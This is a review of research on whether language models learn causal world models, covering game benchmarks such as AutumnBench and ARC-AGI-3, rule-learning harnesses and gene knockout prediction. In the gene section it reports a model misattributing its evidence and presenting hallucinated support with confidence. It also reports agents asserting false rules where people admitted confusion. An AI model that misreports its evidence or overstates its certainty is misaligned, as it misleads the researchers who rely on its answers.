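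The experiments don't close this gap. A fine-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.92 on the original test, which uses systems of up to six variables. On systems of 21 to 24 variables, the accuracy of the much smaller RoBERTa-Large fell to 35%, which is consistent with the theorem. But the descriptions of these larger systems average about 880 to 1,150 tokens, and RoBERTa normally reads at most 512, so it may not have seen all of them. The correct answer in this larger test is also always "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%.

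The paper's main example causes further confusion. A chain and a fork are Markov equivalent, so the description lacks the information needed to separate them, and no amount of feature learning could extract it. Roy and Parbhoo state that the two are not equivalent and that the description therefore contains this information.

To get around this problem, they propose taking the final decision away from the language model. The model suggests up to eight candidate graphs. It then answers yes-or-no questions from a program, such as whether the frequency would change if someone set the radiation, and the program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with the answers. If the program assumes that the model is right 90% of the time, each answer that agrees with one graph but not another multiplies the odds of the first over the second by nine. On Corr2Cause, this raised the F1 score of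 GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, from 0.34 to 0.93 without any further training.

The gain is large and suggests that models reason better about small questions than about one big one. However, the "interventions" in this procedure are only questions to the same language model, which has no information beyond the same list of correlations. The proof assumes that the correct graph is among the candidates and that the model answers correctly more than half the time. If the list fits both the chain and the fork, the model has no basis for its answer about the radiation, so the second assumption is unsupported in the cases where an experiment is necessary.

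The formula also overestimates how quickly the method finds the right graph. For eight candidate graphs and a model that errs 1% of the time, it gives at least a 92% chance of success after one question, but a single yes-or-no answer can't generally identify one graph out of eight. In the experiments, most models needed 8 to 12 rounds.

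## Unfamiliar games

In CausaLab's simulated laboratory, the agent knew which properties a crystal had and what form the equations took. A player starting an unfamiliar video game may not know what the relevant variables are or what form the rules take. The screen shows coloured squares, and the player has to work out which of them belong together as objects, what each key does and sometimes what counts as winning. People can play the same games, so researchers can compare models directly with people.

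### Free exploration in AutumnBench

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Most have 16 by 16 squares, and none has more than five types of object. Some resemble arcade games, others simulate things like growing plants, and 17 include random events. A player first explores a world freely, without points or a goal, knowing only which type of test will follow. The player can press arrow keys, click on squares, wait, or reset the world to its starting state, and decides when to start the test.

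Each world comes with three tests, which makes 129 in all:

- Hidden frames: the player watches a sequence with parts covered up and picks, from six options, what belongs in the covered part of the last frame.
- Changed rule: one of the world's rules changes partway through a session, and the player has to say at which step. A late answer earns partial credit and an early one earns nothing.
- Planning: the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without using resets.

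The planning test comes closest to predicting interventions, because the player has to choose a series of actions based on their expected effects. The changed rule is more like a soft intervention that someone else has made without telling the player.

The team recruited 517 people, and 20 of them attempted each problem. Five models from 2025 made one attempt each: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3 235B. The models often failed. People scored close to perfect, and higher than all five models in every world and on every type of test.

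That comparison overstates how well people do, though. The human score on each problem is the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts, which Warrier and colleagues chose because some online participants put in little effort. So on a problem marked right or wrong, five successes out of 20 are enough for a perfect human score. A model with the same 25% success rate would score zero on three out of four single attempts. The gap between a typical person and a typical model must therefore be smaller than the published one. All five models are also now well over a year old.

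The records of how people and models explored are more informative than their scores. Suppose a block moves just after the player clicks a red square. The click may have caused the move, or the block may move every few steps whatever the player does. To find out, the player can reset the world, wait the same number of steps without clicking, and see whether the block moves again. Resetting lets the player compare what happens with and without the intervention from the same starting point, which is hard to arrange in ordinary play.

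People seem to have done this often. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of their distinct actions, while the two together made up less than 7% of each model's. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of the sequence they had just played, as someone would when changing one thing at a time. The models did this far less.

Warrier and colleagues think that the models didn't recognise resets and waiting as useful experiments. They also found weak belief updating, especially on the hidden-frame test, where models sometimes noticed that the test contradicted a rule they had learned but still used the old rule in their answer. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers only observed the models exploring. They leave to future work whether the models would have scored higher if made to reset more often.

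The evidence on computing power is weaker. In 25 of the worlds, scores rose steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive. The paper concludes that extra computation brought no benefit in the other 18, but a single dip anywhere in the ranking puts a world in that group.

### Games with no stated rules or goal

ARC-AGI-3 is harder than AutumnBench in one respect, because the agent doesn't know the goal even during the test. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, released it in March 2026. At each step, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It gets no list of objects, no rules and no reward along the way. Each game has several levels, and later levels add new mechanisms or combine old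 ones in new ways.

The score measures how few actions an agent needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level of every game without exceeding the median. Exploratory actions count, so an agent that tries every key on every object will score badly even if it eventually wins. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average human tester would have scored about 48%. This is well below 100% because the median leaves out everyone who didn't finish a level, and half of those who finished needed more actions than the median.

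The best model score at launch was 0.51%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. These scores are for games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3%.

### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI looked into the July result because the same model had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn, even if it had already drawn the right conclusion from an experiment. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

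OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings on. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarises old material when the history gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair.

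By September, ARC Prize was testing models both ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses the company's own memory features. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for GPT-6 Astra on the unpublished games:

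| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort matters a good deal in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game every turn, and extra effort partly makes up for the loss. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

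Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol both in the standard harness and with reasoning preserved. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the unpublished ones at every level of effort. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly points out that those two scores come from different harnesses, but her title overstates the harness's role.

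ARC Prize published its results for the year on December 4, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores of three newer models, which the table sets beside those of GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

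GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. The test is now too easy to distinguish the leading models when they use an adapter. Their standard scores still differ widely, but those scores partly measure how well a model writes notes to itself.

The best evidence that these models can predict interventions is how few actions they need. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. To do that, an agent has to learn what an action does from a few attempts and then predict the result of long sequences it has never tried, because trying everything would take too many actions. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected agents to need far more exploration than people, even when they won.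 However, the games are simpler than most real systems. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and closed-ended, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### A world model written in notes

In the standard harness, Astra's visible notes show some of what it had learned. One game, with the identifier s5i5, has coloured mechanisms that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate by clicking on controls. Astra developed a shorthand for it:

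- "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" records the level and how far a part has rotated.
- "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan, with the steps in order.
- "14+=(59,11)" gives the position of a control, apparently the one that lengthens the mechanism with colour 14.

The last note is a small piece of causal knowledge that predicts the result of do(click at 59, 11). Astra could only have learned it by playing, since nobody had told it what any control did.

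ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for the guards' patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. GPT-5-mini often skipped that kind of check in CausaLab, where it stopped early with laws that contradicted its own data.

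ARC Prize describes the notes as compact symbolic world models. It thinks Astra has met ARC-AGI-3's central challenge of forming causal world models efficiently and reaching goals without instructions, but it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist, accepts much of this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules, and he calls the notes "extraordinarily vindicating". But he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. Both readings rely on the notes Astra wrote, so it matters how much of Astra's knowledge those notes contain.

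Astra's public records seem to contain only part of what it knew about the games. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, listed the mechanisms in each of the 25 public games and searched the records for evidence that Astra had recognised them. Of the mechanisms that Astra had the chance to observe, they found such evidence for 77.5% in the standard harness but only 41.2% with the adapter, although Astra completed all 25 games with the adapter and only 12 in the standard harness. With the adapter, much of Astra's knowledge was in reasoning that the adapter preserved but didn't display.

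Notes can also fail to preserve what a model has learned. In the standard harness, Astra correctly recognised 221 main mechanisms but later lost or abandoned 55 of them. With the adapter, it lost or abandoned 4 of 132. The two records differ in what they show, so an exact comparison is unsafe, but losing a quarter of what it had learned would explain many of the unfinished games.

It seems reasonable to count a world model kept in notes as the model's own if the model wrote the notes from its own observations and its actions depend on them. A chemist who keeps a lab notebook still gets credit for the discoveries in it. Astra's notes meet the first condition, because the harness supplied no rules and let Astra decide what to record. The second condition is harder to establish. The most direct test would be to change one note, for example by swapping the recorded positions of two controls,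 and see whether Astra then clicks in the wrong places. Even if it did, the network might also have an internal causal model, which researchers can find only by studying its computation.

Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. This slightly overstates the gain, because when the model scored below 80 on a game, Schema reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Fable 5 for the reruns, scored 99.0%.

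The model wrote the rules in those programs, so the knowledge of the games is its own. The harness's designers introduced the practice of testing rules before relying on them. Programs are also easier to check than shorthand notes, because anyone can run one and see whether it predicts the next screen correctly.

Smaller models can use the same method. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, entered ARC Prize's competition with a compressed open model that had to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested its ideas with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, though it had no training on the test games. Without a record of rejected hypotheses, an agent may forget that an idea failed and test it again.

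### What players conclude while they play

A final score doesn't show how many wrong ideas a player had along the way. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published recordings of 64 people talking aloud while playing the public games. They compared the 144 runs in which a person completed the game with 250 published runs by language models. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling. The researchers checked 100 of its judgements about when a player had recognised a mechanism, and 97 were right.

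Players sometimes correctly predict how a mechanism works before it has ever operated. One person playing a maze game, for example, identified the green square as the goal well before reaching it. People recognised 4.0% of mechanisms in advance, while five agents, each a combination of model and harness, recognised between 7.3% and 11.3%. The agents were therefore somewhat better at prediction, but they still learned roughly nine out of ten mechanisms by seeing them happen. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 mostly reflect learning quickly from experiments and using the results well.

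Players could make some advance predictions because the games are familiar in some ways. Human players compared the game to something familiar in about a quarter of their runs, and agents did so in 22% of their successful runs. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, but dropped the idea after trying it. One agent recognised a version of peg solitaire. Liu and colleagues point out that recognition in advance can also come from clues on the screen or from earlier levels, so it doesn't show that a model had seen the game in training.

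Agents usually recognised a mechanism sooner than people did, on average about 24 actions after it first operated, compared with 91 for people. However, the researchers had told people that detailed commentary mattered more than speed. Agents also wrote more exact rules. One person described an enemy as following the player's path, without saying how far behind it was, and planned a detour to lure it away. An agent in the same game listed the five rows that a patrolling enemy visited and worked out that it returned every eight moves. Rough descriptions like the person's appeared in half of the human runs but only 14% of the agents' successful runs.

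The errors differed more than the successes. The agents' figures here come from 119 successful runs with three harnesses, one of them Schema:

| | People, 144 runs | Agents, 119 runs |
|---|---|---|
| False conclusions about a mechanism | 15 | 593 |
| False conclusions later corrected | 11 | 451 |
| Times they said they didn't understand a rule | 79 | 29 |
| Times they didn't know a level's goal | 57 | 83 |
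| Times they didn't know the goal but had a candidate | 36 | 79 |

False conclusions here include only wrong ideas that the player accepted, not tentative guesses. Agents averaged about five per run, while people averaged one in every ten runs. Agents corrected 76% of theirs, and people corrected 73%.

Liu and colleagues warn that the difference in the first row may arise partly because agents write down their beliefs as explicit claims in notes and code, where a researcher can check them, while people don't say everything they think. False beliefs that people keep to themselves aren't counted. The true gap is probably much smaller than fifty to one.

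But this caveat doesn't easily explain the third row. If agents wrote down more of everything, they should also have written "I don't understand this rule" more often than people said it, and they did so less than half as often per run. When agents don't understand something, they seem to make a specific claim where a person would admit confusion. The harnesses may contribute to this, since they prompt agents for rules that a program can run or a test can check, and the reminders to keep talking may have led people to voice more confusion. But agents said more often than people that they didn't know a level's goal, though they nearly always had a candidate.

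The study found no correction for 142 of the agents' false conclusions, though all of these runs ended in success. An agent can evidently win while being wrong about part of a game, as long as the error doesn't affect the winning moves. As in CausaLab, a correct result doesn't show that the agent has worked out the whole mechanism.

### A rule that changes without warning

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same after the player learns them, but a real system can change and make a correct note false. In October 2026, Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested this in *EvoBelief*, using a set of simple grid worlds called MiniGrid. In their version, a locked door separates two rooms, three keys lie on the floor, and the agent has to pick up a box in the far room. The red key matches the door but never opens it. The blue key opens it for the first 20 rounds and the green key for rounds 21 to 40,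 and the agent isn't told about the change.

EvoBelief is a harness that stores what the agent learns about the world as separate rules, outside the language model. Every rule has the same form: if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will happen. The agent treats a rule differently at each stage of its life:

1. An unexpected result suggests a rule, such as "the blue key opens the door". At this point the agent may test the rule but can't rely on it.
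2. Later observations and deliberate experiments count for or against it. The event that first suggested the rule is never enough to establish it.
3. After enough support from separate rounds and tests, the agent can use the rule to predict results and make plans.
4. A counterexample narrows the rule or suspends it. The agent retires the rule if repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

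If the blue key fails in round 21, the agent loses its established rule about the blue key and starts experimenting again. It can use a rule about the green key once that rule has passed its own tests. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gets no further training at any point.

Two versions of the game add further unexpected rules. In the first, the agent can lift the box only when the door is shut and its hands are empty. In the second, using the key only unlocks the door, and the agent must then operate the door with empty hands to open it. A third version is a control, because the model can often solve it with its ordinary expectations. The table gives the percentage of rounds that each system completed before and after the switch. WorldEvolver is an earlier harness that also updates its knowledge when a prediction fails.

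| System | Box rule: before / after | Door rule: before / after | Control: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no learned rules | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 48 / 50 |
| WorldEvolver | 0 / 0 | 7 / 17 | 20 / 27 |
| EvoBelief | 62 / 95 | 78 / 82 | 83 / 78 |

EvoBelief's score with the box rule was higher after the switch because the agent had used many of the early rounds for experiments. By round 21 it had already learned how to lift the box, and that rule hadn't changed, so it had to relearn only the key. This is an advantage of storing rules separately, because a successful procedure stored as a whole would fail as soon as one step became wrong.

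The researchers developed the system on the same sequences of rounds they used for the first two versions, which could have inflated those scores. But on three fresh sequences, EvoBelief completed 70% of rounds, compared with 1% for the same model without learned rules. When the team also shuffled the names of the colours and rooms, it completed 81%, so the rules must have come from what the agent observed, not from what words like "red key" suggest.

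EvoBelief also provides some of the evidence that is missing for Astra's notes, by showing that the agent's actions depended on its stored world model. When the agent could not use its learned rules, its success fell to the level of the unaided model. It also did worse when it ran the same experiments and stored the same rules but couldn't carry out plans based on them. Removing the experiments was just as harmful, because the important rules then never gained enough support.

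In ALFWorld, the household text game, a false prediction can make an agent fail a task. In one example, two agents each hold a mug and have to cool it, but the fridge is across the kitchen. The agent without learned rules predicts that the command to cool the mug will work from where it stands. The command has no effect, and the agent runs out of moves before it can recover. The agent with EvoBelief had already learned, from cooling bread and lettuce, that the command works only at the open fridge. It walks there first and finishes the task in ten moves. Over 134 ALFWorld tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 66% of the time with EvoBelief and 43% with the same setup but no learned rules.

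The method also worked for a numerical law. In a simulated laboratory called Reactor Lab, the agent has to measure crystals, work out how one of their properties determines a reactor's resonance frequency, and set the reactor accordingly. Before accepting a law, EvoBelief had to commit to a prediction for a crystal it hadn't yet tried. With GPT-5.4, it completed 10 of 12 laboratories at normal difficulty and 7 of 12 harder ones. Three other agent systems, one of them designed to form hypotheses, completed none.

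These tests all describe the world to the agent in text, so it doesn't have to identify objects from a grid of colours, as it would in ARC-AGI-3. Trying a key in the MiniGrid door also gives an unambiguous result every time. In a system with random events, the right key might work only some of the time, and Wang and colleagues expect that an agent would then need statistical tests, not just a fixed number of confirmations, before accepting a rule.

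## Gene knockouts

The agents in games and simulated laboratories could try an action before they had to predict its effects. Biologists often want a prediction so that they can avoid the experiment. Human cells have about 20,000 genes, so there are about 200 million pairs to switch off together, too many for any laboratory to test.

A gene holds the instructions for a protein. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the number of copies, called the gene's expression, shows how active the gene is. Knocking out a gene literally removes a variable from a real system. Databases list many of the links between genes, but nobody has the complete causal graph or its equations.

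Most of the evidence comes from perturbation screens, in which biologists silence one gene per cell, with different genes in different cells, and measure the expression of thousands of other genes in every cell. They compare the cells in which a given gene is silenced with control cells. One screen of K562, a line of leukaemia cells, covers 9,851 silenced genes and more than 900,000 cells. Because the biologists decide which gene to silence, a confounder inside the cell can't explain a difference from the controls. The usual method, CRISPR interference, turns a gene down without deleting it, which biologists call a knockdown. It is therefore closer to do(gene = low) than to removing the gene.

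### Asking a language model

Wu, Littman and colleagues built a question set called PerturbQA from screens of four cell lines (*Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language*, 2025). A typical question is whether silencing gene A in K562 cells changes the expression of gene B. If it does, a second question is whether B's expression rises or falls.

The researchers split the data by silenced gene. In K562, 1,564 silenced genes supply the examples and another 267 the test questions. A method can therefore learn how B responds when other genes are silenced, but not what silencing A does. The results might still have been in a language model's training data, since two of the screens date from 2022. Scores are about the same on the other two, which came out in 2024, so earlier publication doesn't seem to have helped much.

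Only 13% of the K562 test pairs show a change, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 87% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a pair with a change above a pair without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They calculated AUROC separately for each affected gene and averaged the results, so a method that only identified the genes that respond to almost anything, such as those involved in stress, would still score 0.5.

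The table gives the range of scores over the four cell lines. The language model is Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Does B change? | Up or down? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, answering directly | 0.51–0.52 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Llama 3, weighing evidence for and against | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.53 |
| "Yes" if A and B are known to interact physically | 0.52–0.54 | – |
| Average result for related pairs, no language model | 0.55–0.58 | 0.50 |
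| SUMMER | 0.58–0.61 | 0.62–0.66 |

SUMMER is the researchers' own method. All three versions of Llama 3 received descriptions of both genes, summarised from databases, and with those alone the model did no better than chance. SUMMER adds up to 15 experimental results for related gene pairs and a list of guiding questions. Most of its gain in predicting whether gene B changes seems to come from the added results, because simply averaging them does nearly as well. The language model appears to contribute more to predicting the direction of the change. But averaging scored exactly 0.50 on direction in every case, so it may just have been a poor baseline for that question.

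These are weak scores from a small, old model, and the study didn't test how well biologists answer the same questions. The model's abstentions were also a poor guide to what it didn't know. When it weighed the evidence without any experimental results, it was at chance both on whether B changes and on the direction of the change. But it gave no usable answer to 36% of the questions about direction, mostly because it abstained, and to only 2% of the questions about whether B changes.

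### Plausible pathways and wrong predictions

Wu and colleagues read 300 of SUMMER's answers to find out what went wrong. A common mistake was to reverse cause and effect. Suppose that gene C affects A, and that B is related to C. Silencing A doesn't affect C, so B should stay the same. In such cases, SUMMER took into account that the three genes were connected but not that C was upstream of A, and predicted that B would change.

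Other answers joined facts that don't belong together. In one, the model inferred that a gene called TXNIP should behave like two genes that mitochondria use to produce energy, because TXNIP has a role in oxidative stress, which is related to mitochondria. The comparison was misleading because TXNIP acts upstream of stress genes and has nothing to do with how healthy mitochondria work.

The model could also misreport its evidence. When asked whether silencing AARS2 affects AAK1, it had examples showing that silencing MTIF2 doesn't affect SPHK1 and that silencing CLPX doesn't affect PTCD1. Its answer presented both as results of silencing AARS2. It also listed AAK1 among the genes that the examples had shown to be unaffected, although that was what it had to predict. These were confident hallucinations, whether or not the final answer of "no" was right. The paper presents the answer as an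 ordinary sample of the method's output and doesn't mention the error.

Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PertReason*, measured how often explanations and predictions disagree. Their questions have three possible answers (up, down or unchanged), and the model must also list the chain of interactions that leads from the silenced gene to the affected one. A chain implies a direction. Silencing starts the signal at −1, each activating link keeps its sign, and each inhibiting link reverses it. If A activates M and M inhibits B, the result is

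(−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1

so silencing A should raise B. But if B is already as active as it can be, nothing will happen. A model can therefore describe a correct chain and still predict the wrong result.

When the prompt included candidate pathways, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, not yet trained on perturbation data, could copy most of the chain from the prompt, and it gave an acceptable chain but the wrong answer in 53% of cases. Without the pathways, it did so in only 3% of cases, and it more often gave the right answer with a wrong chain (27%). Training on perturbation data made the model much more accurate, but without pathways in the prompt, 42% of its responses still had the right answer but a wrong chain.

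Some of those chains may not be wrong. Kim and colleagues built the reference chains from databases and kept the ones that agreed with the measured result. An expert who checked 160 of these reference chains judged 58% to be supported by the literature, 39% uncertain and 3% unsupported. A model may also have found a valid route that the reference leaves out.

### The additive and no-change baselines

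General text may be poor preparation for these questions. Several teams have instead trained large networks on gene expression measured in millions of individual cells. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep models with very simple formulas. These models were trained on cell data, not text, so the results don't directly measure what language models can do.

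In the first test, the models had to predict what happens when an experimenter changes two genes at once. The "no change" baseline always predicts the expression seen in control cells. The additive baseline adds the two single effects:

both = A alone + B alone − controls

Here is an invented example of a double knockout. Expression is on a logarithmic scale, where each step of 1 is a doubling.

| Gene | Controls | A off | B off | Additive prediction | No-change prediction | Measured with both off |
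|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Z | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

For gene X, the additive prediction is 6 + 7 − 8 = 5. In ordinary units, one knockout cuts expression to a quarter and the other to a half, so together they should cut it to an eighth. The error, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, is √(0.5² + 0² + 2²) ≈ 2.1 for the additive baseline and √(2.5² + 2² + 4²) ≈ 5.1 for predicting no change.

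Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used data from K562 cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes, rather than switching them off. The additive formula is the same in both cases. Each deep model trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. All of them had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which used no data on pairs.

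Adding works well because genes seldom interact strongly. Out of 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, only about 4% differed detectably from the sum of the single effects. Biologists are most interested in these exceptions, which the additive baseline can't predict. In the example, X falls by less than the sum (a buffering interaction) and Z rises by more (a synergistic one). None of the deep models found interactions better than the no-change baseline. That baseline implies an interaction wherever the single effects add up to a large change, as for X, where it predicts 8 and adding predicts 5. The deep models also mostly predicted buffering, and their predictions of synergy were rarely right.

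The second test is closer to PerturbQA, because the models had to predict the effect of silencing a gene for which they had no perturbation data. The researchers had no single-gene effects to add, so they used two other baselines, the average response to all the silenced genes in the training data and a simple linear model. None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline.

The best method was a linear model trained on a screen of another cell line. Pretraining on large atlases of cells helped only slightly. These atlases mostly record cells nobody has intervened on, so the result is consistent with observational data being less useful than experimental data for predicting the effects of interventions.

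Earlier claims for such models rested on comparisons with weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, compared it with a baseline that assumes nothing changes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four data sets, all from well-studied cell lines, but other groups have reached similar conclusions. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep models.

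### The dispute over metrics

An average is hard to beat partly because silencing different genes often has similar effects. Suppose that silencing any of three genes raises the expression of the same stress gene by 3 and that of one other gene, different in each case, by 1. The changes in the four affected genes are (3, 1, 0, 0) for the first knockdown, (3, 0, 1, 0) for the second and (3, 0, 0, 1) for the third. Averaging the last two to predict the first gives (3, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The correlation between predicted and measured changes, a common metric called Pearson delta, is 0.87, even though the prediction contains nothing specific to the first knockdown.

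*Systema*, a testing framework designed to look past such shared effects, found that simple averages performed about as well as three established deep models across ten data sets. A common metric can therefore make both the averages and the deep models look better than they are. In several newer benchmarks, deep models do beat the baselines on some metrics. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, concludes that the question is unsettled and that the metric should depend on the intended use. That is reasonable, but the negative result doesn't depend on a single metric. For pairs of genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result when they tried Pearson delta and several selections of genes.

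For someone choosing which gene to silence, the effects specific to each gene matter most. In November 2026, *How Far Can Linear Go?* tested for these effects directly by checking whether the silenced gene could be identified from the predicted profile. The predictions of two models, GenePert and State, contained gene-specific information for the knockdowns and cell lines they had trained on, but not for new ones.

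Predictions can be even less accurate when a method is applied to a different screen. In *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026), a method that worked within one screen made predictions that correlated negatively with the results of two others (−0.14 and −0.27). A simpler control method failed by almost the same amount, so the cause may be differences between the screens more than a fault in the first method.

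### Language models trained on perturbation data

In 2026, several teams trained language models on the results of screens. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors* (Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford, 2026) starts from a simple but strong baseline, which predicts the effect of silencing a gene by looking up related genes in biological databases and averaging the measured effects of silencing those. If silencing three related genes changed the expression of gene X by 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the prediction is 0.8. Fawkes and colleagues compare genes to the parts of a car. Breaking one part of the suspension has effects more like those of breaking another part of the suspension than those of breaking the engine.

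This average beat almost every deep model they compared it with. They then let a language model edit the list of related genes by adding or removing genes. The first number in each cell below is Pearson delta. The second is a retrieval score, which measures how well a prediction distinguishes the right knockdown from the others, with 0.5 as chance.

| Method | K562 | RPE1 | HepG2 | Jurkat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
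| Average of related genes | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.49 / 0.72 |
| Same, with list edited by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.74 |
| Repeating the experiment | 0.74 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 0.97 | 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.96 |

The last row estimates how well one half of the cells predicts the other half, so no method is likely to do much better than that. For the simple average, RPE1 has the highest Pearson delta but the lowest retrieval score, which suggests that much of the apparent success there comes from effects that many knockdowns share.

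Gemini's edits made almost no difference. Fawkes and colleagues then trained a small Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its edits improved the prediction. Halfway through training, its Pearson delta on K562 was 0.62, compared with 0.60 for the unedited list. After full training, it beat the unedited list in all four cell lines and matched the best existing deep model. The gain was small, and they present the method as a proof of concept because the training is expensive. The language model only chooses which measured effects to average and never predicts an effect itself.

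However, the trained model also got better at PerturbQA's questions about whether a gene changes, which its training had not included, so it did learn something more general.

Kim and colleagues report a much larger gain from training a model to answer directly. Their metric is balanced accuracy, the average success rate over the three possible answers, so guessing scores 0.33. GPT-5.4 scored 0.39 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.44 on a sample of 1,991 questions about drugs and silenced genes. On the full set, the small Qwen3 model rose from 0.36 to 0.70 after training on worked explanations and then reinforcement learning. It scored 0.79 when both the silenced gene and the cell line were new, though that test covered only 12 silenced genes.

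These results call for caution because the test included only questions for which the researchers could find a pathway that agreed with the outcome. For "unchanged" questions, this meant that the affected gene was always either nearly silent or close to its maximum at the start. The prompts included information about starting levels, so the trained model may have learned part of this pattern, which GPT-5.6 Sol had no chance to learn. The main comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as the affected gene's usual response in the training data.

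In *AROMA* (2026), general-purpose language models did worst on PerturbQA's data, while a model trained on those data did best and lost little accuracy on an unseen cell line. Extra training may not always be necessary, since the system in *Progressive Multi-Agent Reasoning for Biological Perturbation Prediction* (2026) beat earlier methods on PerturbQA by dividing the work among several language-model agents.

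Drug experiments can serve as training data too. In *PertMind*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for correctly predicting whether a drug raises a gene's expression, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The model improved on cell lines that weren't in its training data. But the same drugs and genes could appear in training, and the prompt could include the measured effect of the same drug on the same gene in another cell line. The model therefore often had to judge whether a known effect would carry over to a new cell line.

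The 2025 finding has held up fairly well. Language models trained on perturbation data clearly outperform untrained ones, and some outperform the deep models that lost to simple baselines. But when Fawkes and colleagues compared a trained language model directly with a strong simple baseline, the language model's advantage was only a few hundredths.

### Hiding the gene names

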